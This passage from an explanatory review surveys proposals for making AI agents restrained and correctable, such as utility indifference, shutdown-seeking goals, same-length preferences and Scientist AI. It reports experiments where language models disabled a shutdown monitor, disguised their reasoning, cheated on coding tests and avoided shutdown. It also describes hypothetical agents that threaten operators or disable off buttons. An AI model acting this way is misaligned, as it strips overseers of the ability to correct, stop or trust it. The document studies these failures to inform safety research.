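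They then consider a robot that somehow keeps all the omitted attributes constant. On the video site, it could raise revenue and engagement from 4 to 5 but could not change diversity or well-being. The total would rise from 18 to 20, the highest possible in this example. In general, if the objective values the listed attributes as the person does, every gain for this robot is also a gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take this as theoretical support for avoiding impact, but they expect it to be difficult to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of attributes unchanged.

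The result is better support for a strict limit on impact than for a small penalty. A robot that is penalised ε for each unit of impact will still reduce diversity if the gain in revenue is large enough, just as the agent in the earlier example accepts the maximum impact to prevent harm. The theorem also applies only to robots that keep trying to improve their scores, so it does not cover an agent that does nothing.

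In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem shows only that people would suffer if the omitted attributes could fall far enough. In one of his examples, the world starts with 2 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The condition holds, but the total rises from 4 to about 4.25 because beauty cannot fall below zero.

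The condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. Neth sees no reason why a limit on how bad things can get would stop an incomplete objective from doing damage.

He proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", the best possible states never have all the omitted attributes at their minimum. A robot that maximises the incomplete objective therefore misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the starting point. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. In that case, the robot eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

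The video site satisfies Actual Balance because, if diversity falls to zero, the other three attributes can total at most about 17.3, less than the original 18. Actual Balance is easier than compactness to apply to questions about inaction, since it compares the robot's final state directly with the existing one. But Neth's results, like the original theorem, concern only the long run and don't show how soon things will start to get worse.

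Neth also doubts that holding omitted attributes constant is practical. Designers often leave an attribute out because they cannot measure it, so they may not be able to tell whether the robot has changed it. An AI might learn to recognise some of these changes without an explicit list, but the designer would have to trust its judgement on the attributes that people are least able to check.

### What a better definition could repair

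A better definition could remove several of these failures. Capping impact stops the agent from chasing vast penalties, and comparing probabilities stops it from forcing the world to match a forecast. Measuring changes in the world, instead of the agent's own abilities, means that what its helpers do is counted too. Defining the null action as "no AI of this kind acts" deals with backups, if the designer can say which systems count.

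The repairs can conflict. A baseline that starts before the agent has acted counts the effects of a helper built later, but also gives the agent a reason to offset its earlier actions. Ignoring unforeseeable effects solves the problem of chaos, but makes the measure depend on the agent's understanding.

Other failures do not depend on how the designer defines impact. If H contains all harm, the agent has a motive to prevent harm from any source, and the penalty makes doing so less attractive without ruling it out. Limiting H to harm that the agent causes removes this motive only if the agent is certain that doing nothing will never count as causing harm, and a capable agent that can imagine someone breaking into its computers will not be certain.

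Any measure that the agent calculates itself also relies on a model that the agent could distort. A measure that permits useful actions needs a way to separate them from harmful ones. A designer can avoid the second problem by giving up on usefulness, for example by using the penalty of 1.01.

These arguments all assume an agent that maximises the function its designer wrote down. TurnTrout now considers it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals. In his view, rewards shape an AI's internal workings during training, and the AI need not end up wanting the reward. A trained system might therefore never look for the loopholes described here, or might never acquire the preference for inaction.

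## Other ways to encode restraint

The harm-and-impact function puts harm and impact on one scale, so a large enough reduction in harm can justify a large impact. Most rival proposals are meant to make the agent corrigible (disposed to accept correction or shutdown by its operators) rather than make it leave the world alone, because an agent that meddles is less dangerous if people can stop it.

### Penalties, bonuses and indifference

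*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what a utility function should achieve for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but should not cause or prevent the press. Any machines it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all these conditions.

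An obvious approach is to subtract points for deceiving the operators or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still gain from deceiving people, so it would search for tricks that the designer's definition of deception had missed. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. The impact penalty has the same weakness if H contains all harm.

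A designer can also reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 8.8. If disabling the button reduces utility by only 0.5, the agent gets 9.5 by doing so, so it disables the button. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent does better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Only a reward equal to the value of normal work removes both motives, and that value changes with the agent's prospects.

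Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. Let N be the normal utility function and S one that rewards shutting down safely. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action a and then maximises

U = N if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

If the agent expects 10 from normal work and 3 from shutting down, f is 7. If it wins a lottery and expects 500 from normal work, f rises to 497. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, and will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

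However, the agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command, because f compensates it for any loss of utility under S.

The correction can also make the agent arrange its own shutdown. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent instead builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value of N given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its button might plan to do something destructive after a bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

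Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the coin problem, but they consider the machinery problem harder. They also note that S is hard to define. An agent that is halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping its cranes at once, while dismantling the building safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

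Goals about final states make correction difficult. Suppose an agent will end up in place A, B or C, and its utility depends only on which one. The operators are about to send it to A, but it can disable their controls and choose for itself. It has a reason to do this unless it already likes A at least as much as B and C, in which case it hardly needed correcting. With n places and no ties, A comes first in only 1/n of the possible rankings.

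The agent will accept correction to any of the three places only if all three have the same utility, so its utility function must be constant. Extra utility for being corrected would break the tie, but it would also give the agent a reason to seek correction when the operators would have left it alone.

This argument does not apply to scores that depend on what would happen by default. Attainable utility preservation can penalise an agent for escaping a shutdown that would otherwise have happened, but only in a narrow range of cases.

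### An AI that seeks its own shutdown

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. To make it useful, its operators put obstacles in its way, so they might lock the off button in a safe and give the AI access after it has done enough work. If the safe has a cryptographic lock, an AI that learns to break codes will use that skill to shut itself down, so the goal also works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

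Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as the AI's computing use falling below some threshold, and training the AI by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button. They admit that the AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button, so that pressing it wouldn't cause a shutdown.

Unlike the cauldron robot, an AI that has reached this goal can do nothing more to make sure of it, so it would have to take any extreme precautions, such as building Arbital's second agent, beforehand. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to overpower humanity first would be riskier for the AI than simply trying to shut down, because people might stop it. This is a good reply, but it is less convincing for an AI that people cannot stop.

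The main objection to giving an AI the goal of being shut down is that it would manipulate people into shutting it down. If doing its job gives it a 95% chance of being shut down and threatening the operators gives it a 99% chance, it will threaten them. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but instead draws disturbing pictures so that people will shut it down.

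Goldstein and Robinson propose responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, in which the AI keeps running with too little computing power to scheme but does not quite get what it wants. If that fails, the AI is off and the designers can improve the next version. This trial and error works only if people can survive the early errors. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may be impossible to build a suitable environment for a superintelligent AI.

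A shutdown-seeking AI is also not fully corrigible. It would let people switch it off, but it might resist losing its shutdown goal, since that would make shutdown less likely.

### Comparing only histories of equal length

Thornley proposes that an agent should prefer one history to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent has incomplete preferences, like the person who cannot choose between jobs in Lagos and Lima. With some further conditions, this makes the agent maximise expected utility as if it could not affect when it will be shut down.

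Suppose an agent will get 10 units of utility if it runs until noon and 30 if it runs until evening, and there is a 90% chance that its operators will shut it down at noon. It can reduce that chance to 1% by giving up 1 unit. An ordinary maximiser does so because this raises its expected utility from 12 to 28.8. An agent with same-length preferences compares only histories that end at the same time. Giving up the unit would leave it with 9 instead of 10 if it stops at noon, and 29 instead of 30 if it runs until evening, so it doesn't interfere with the shutdown.

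*Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests the proposal and describes the aim as an agent that never gives anything up to shift probability between runs of different lengths. Agents learned to collect coins in gridworlds where pressing a button changed how long the game lasted. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as they could in the time they had, and for choosing at random between game lengths. They scored close to the maximum on both.

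Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that choosing randomly can lose an agent much of its reward. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step game, or press a button to extend the game to five steps and collect two. If it chooses each length half the time, it collects 1.5 coins on average, while an agent that always presses the button collects two. If the longer game offers 100 coins instead, the averages are 50.5 and 100.

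Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for tax evasion: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out how not paying affects the chance of jail, just as the agent ignores how its actions affect how long it will run.

Some of the loss is unavoidable, because an agent that gives up coins to run for longer has a motive to resist shutdown, and the proposal is meant to remove that motive. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

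Hudson (2026) raises a different problem in *Corrigibility Transformation*: the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. It might spend its last hours before shutdown preparing to operate afterward, even though it almost certainly won't. Same-length preferences also do not limit harm or impact while the agent is running. An agent that levels a forest to make paperclips could satisfy them perfectly, as long as it did not give up resources to postpone its shutdown.

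### Putting shutdown first

A designer could also give obedience strict priority over everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains why a finite bonus for obeying does not achieve this. If the bonus is 8 and each task is worth 5, the agent will abandon one task to obey a shutdown command, but not three, because it would lose 15 to gain 8. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 5 is no larger than infinity plus 2, so the agent could no longer tell a good task from a poor one.

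One way to encode restraint is to give each option a list of scores instead of a single number. The agent compares options by obedience first and uses the task score only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of small gains in a lower-priority score can outweigh a loss in a higher-priority one.

Obedience has to depend on what the person has asked for, so the top score goes to shutting down when asked and to staying on otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent may not learn this from examples. If the data do not record what people asked for, the agent may learn to prefer whichever option people chose more often. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building in the top level and letting the agent learn only the task scores.

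Strict priority becomes unworkable when the top level is uncertain. If "do not kill" comes first, a robot may refuse to drive to get coffee, because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a shutdown command is much clearer and that people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over when an autopilot switches off.

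This reply works if the agent only has to decide whether to obey, as in their model. In practice, a shutdown mechanism can fail, and an agent that put obedience first could always make failure a little less likely. Soares and colleagues warned of an agent that uses valuable resources to repeatedly verify that it can still shut down.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five goals in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact and do its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these goals, with weights far enough apart to protect the higher priorities. For example, the weights could be 15, 7, 6, 5 and 1, with the task score between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, a difference of 30 after weighting. The other four goals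 together can change the sum by at most 26, so the agent waits.

A weighted sum is still a single score, so small gains can add up over many steps. Nayebi proves a multi-step guarantee, but it applies only to an agent that gives very little weight to future rewards. The guarantee uses a discount factor, γ, so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one. Three safety margins must each exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is roughly the sum of the weights. One of these margins is always smaller than the weight on impact, which is less than a quarter of M, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9.

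The design also brings back the difficulties of measuring impact. Its fourth level is a form of attainable utility preservation that compares each action with a symbolic null action. The weight on impact must be large enough that the smallest possible impact penalty outweighs any gain from the task. If that penalty were 0.0001, like the impact of the email in the earlier example, the impact weight would have to be more than 20,000 times the task weight.

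### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes almost any goal and produces a version that accepts correction. The designer lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to block them in other ways. For each choice, the agent receives an immediate reward equal to the value it would expect under the original goal if it refused all updates. It receives this reward whether it refuses or accepts updates, and a small bonus if it accepts.

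In Hudson's example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It could detour to press a button that disables such requests. The table gives invented values for the agent's options, with a bonus of 0.1.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
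| Make the detour and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Make the detour and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent still goes straight to the target, since its reason for taking the quickest route hasn't changed, but it accepts any request to shut down because it no longer has a reason to refuse.

The transformation also avoids the coin problem. If the agent refuses all updates, building an arm to press the button does not change the value of tails, so building the arm is worth no more than watching the toss, which is still worth 5. The counterfactual is a world where the agent refuses a request, whereas utility indifference uses only the cases where nobody makes a request.

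In Hudson's gridworld tests, the transformation usually produced the intended response to shutdown signals, while the standard methods almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When their goal was to pass the tests, they disabled the monitor 73.4% of the time and tried to disguise their reasoning 17.3% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, these rates fell to 1.0% and 0.1%.

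The models still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, compared with 87% before. The transformation made them accept shutdown but did not make them behave better in other ways. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop, or may block a request by accident. Hudson suggests adding incentives for cautious behaviour, but that would bring back the problem of defining caution.

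The transformation also has a gap when the agent builds other agents. An extended version penalises the agent for creating any that would not accept correction, but the designer must already have a list of the actions that create such agents. Even the basic version works only if refusal is the way to block updates that loses the least utility. If the agent can block them in some other way without losing utility, the transformation does not discourage it.

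### Whether shutdown needs a special goal

Thorstad questions whether designers need such elaborate methods to prevent a catastrophe. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but once he asks, the dog prefers to drop it and does. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an AI that cares about human wishes has a further reason to comply.

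He also examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down.

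Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence that models would resist shutdown in a real catastrophe, since nothing in the experiment was dangerous and the instructions were unclear. Benavoli and colleagues point to the more worrying fact that most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over what a user writes.

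Thorstad's argument is a good reply to anyone who claims to have proved that capable agents will resist shutdown. It is less useful to a designer who wants protection in case the AI does not care about people's wishes. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is uncertain which drugs give people the most satisfaction and tries to find out. If its designers told it to stop drugging people, it would still resist being switched off, because their objection would not change its basic goal.

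Thorstad answers that an AI can be far from perfectly obedient and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after a clear warning. He compares it to his dog, which does not always obey him but will not eat him. His argument is plausible for an AI that has learned some ordinary concern for people, but the case for a separate shutdown mechanism is strongest when nobody knows whether the AI has learned it.

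### Removing preferences altogether

The research organisation LawZero is working on Scientist AI, an AI with no preferences about what happens in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the design as a system that develops theories to explain data and uses them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that the Predictor, the main component of Scientist AI, is safe. The Predictor's training data would distinguish facts from claims. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives the example that the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but Ptolemy did write that it does. A system trained on such data could learn what people say and want without adopting their beliefs or goals.

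Training would also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor could predict that a warning would cause a bank run, but training would not favour a version whose answers caused or prevented bank runs.

A separate program, called the scaffold, would pursue goals and propose actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), it proposes deploying a software patch. The Predictor then estimates the probability of specified harms with and without the patch. Suppose these are 1% and 0.1%. The odds of harm are about 10 times higher with the patch, a difference of about 2.3 in log-odds. If the designers had set the limit on this difference at 1, the system would block the patch.

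Like the harm-and-impact function, this guardrail needs a definition of harm and a null action, but it uses them only to veto proposals. The Predictor is not supposed to have the goal of reducing harm, so it has no reason to seize control to prevent it. The guardrail could still allow a takeover that reduced the total chance of harm from 5% to 0.1%, unless the designers had listed the takeover itself as a harm. Restraint therefore also depends on what the scaffold proposes.

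The safety case covers harms that would require many coordinated errors by the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how accurately they fit the training target. If R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and training can multiply that share by at most C, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

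The mathematics is simple, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because few random systems would make exactly the mistakes that a harmful plan requires, and that C is small because training never rewards those mistakes for their consequences. A hidden goal could still arise by accident. They propose measuring C and R in practice but do not give values.

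In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter objected that the line between predictors and agents is too sharp, because a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its highest-rated moves. Another participant replied that a dangerous agent chooses its outputs to bring about certain outcomes, whereas a predictor's outputs depend only on what is true, regardless of how people use them. This difference is real but matters less if people copy a predictor's suggestions straight into a robot, as the first commenter's side expected many to do.

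The reply also sets aside predictions that affect whether they come true. If forecasting a bank run can cause one, either "there will be a run" or "there will be no run" could turn out to be accurate once announced. The Scientist AI design deals with this by asking the Predictor what would happen if it gave each answer, then having the scaffold choose between them by explicit rules. Fornasiere and colleagues say evaluating these hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

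Much of the design also remains to be built. Bengio and colleagues state what the method for separating facts from claims must do but do not give a finished algorithm. LawZero notes that the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that use the Predictor.

### Which designs are less contrived

The table shows which parts of the harm-and-impact function each design still needs, and what else its designer must define.

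| Design | Harm | Impact | Null action | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | No | No | No | Safe shutdown |
| Shutdown-seeking AI | No | No | No | Shutdown, and obstacles to it |
| Same-length preferences | No | No | No | When a history ends |
| Shutdown first | No | No | No | A clear shutdown command |
| Nayebi's five levels | No | Yes | Yes, for comparison | Truthfulness, approval and a working switch |
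| Corrigibility transformation | No | No | No | An official channel for updates |
| Scientist AI with guardrail | Yes | No | Yes, abstaining | Facts separated from claims |

The designs that avoid all three definitions restrain the agent only when someone tries to stop or correct it. A designer who wants restraint earlier has to specify what the agent should avoid, which is why the other two designs still need a definition of harm or impact.

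Shutdown-seeking and same-length preferences are less gerrymandered than the harm-and-impact function, because whether a machine is running and how long it has run are simple features of the world. Both preferences are also short to describe. When we count utility functions, shutdown-seeking is at least as rare as maximising paperclips. This count doesn't apply to same-length preferences, because no utility function represents them.

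Utility indifference and the corrigibility transformation look more contrived. Designers chose their corrections purely to produce a certain behaviour, and the corrections depend on the agent's own forecasts of what would happen if nobody pressed the button or if the agent refused an update. But each adds only a few lines to the goal it modifies, and both yield definite predictions, including the embarrassing one about the coin. Hudson proves that some of this artificiality is unavoidable. If an agent has enough possible actions, any goal that makes it indifferent to interruption halfway through an action must score the choice itself and ignore its results.

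Giving shutdown strict priority is simple to state, but Nayebi's version is at least as contrived as the harm-and-impact function. It has a similar impact term and four others, with weights chosen to make the proof work.

Same-length preferences and the corrigibility transformation have the best evidence so far that an agent would acquire and keep the intended disposition, since researchers have trained small agents to behave in both ways. A shutdown-seeking AI has a reason to keep its goal, even when its designers might want to change it. The Predictor in Scientist AI is supposed to have no goal, so any arbitrary choices are in the guardrail's list of harms and the limit it uses.
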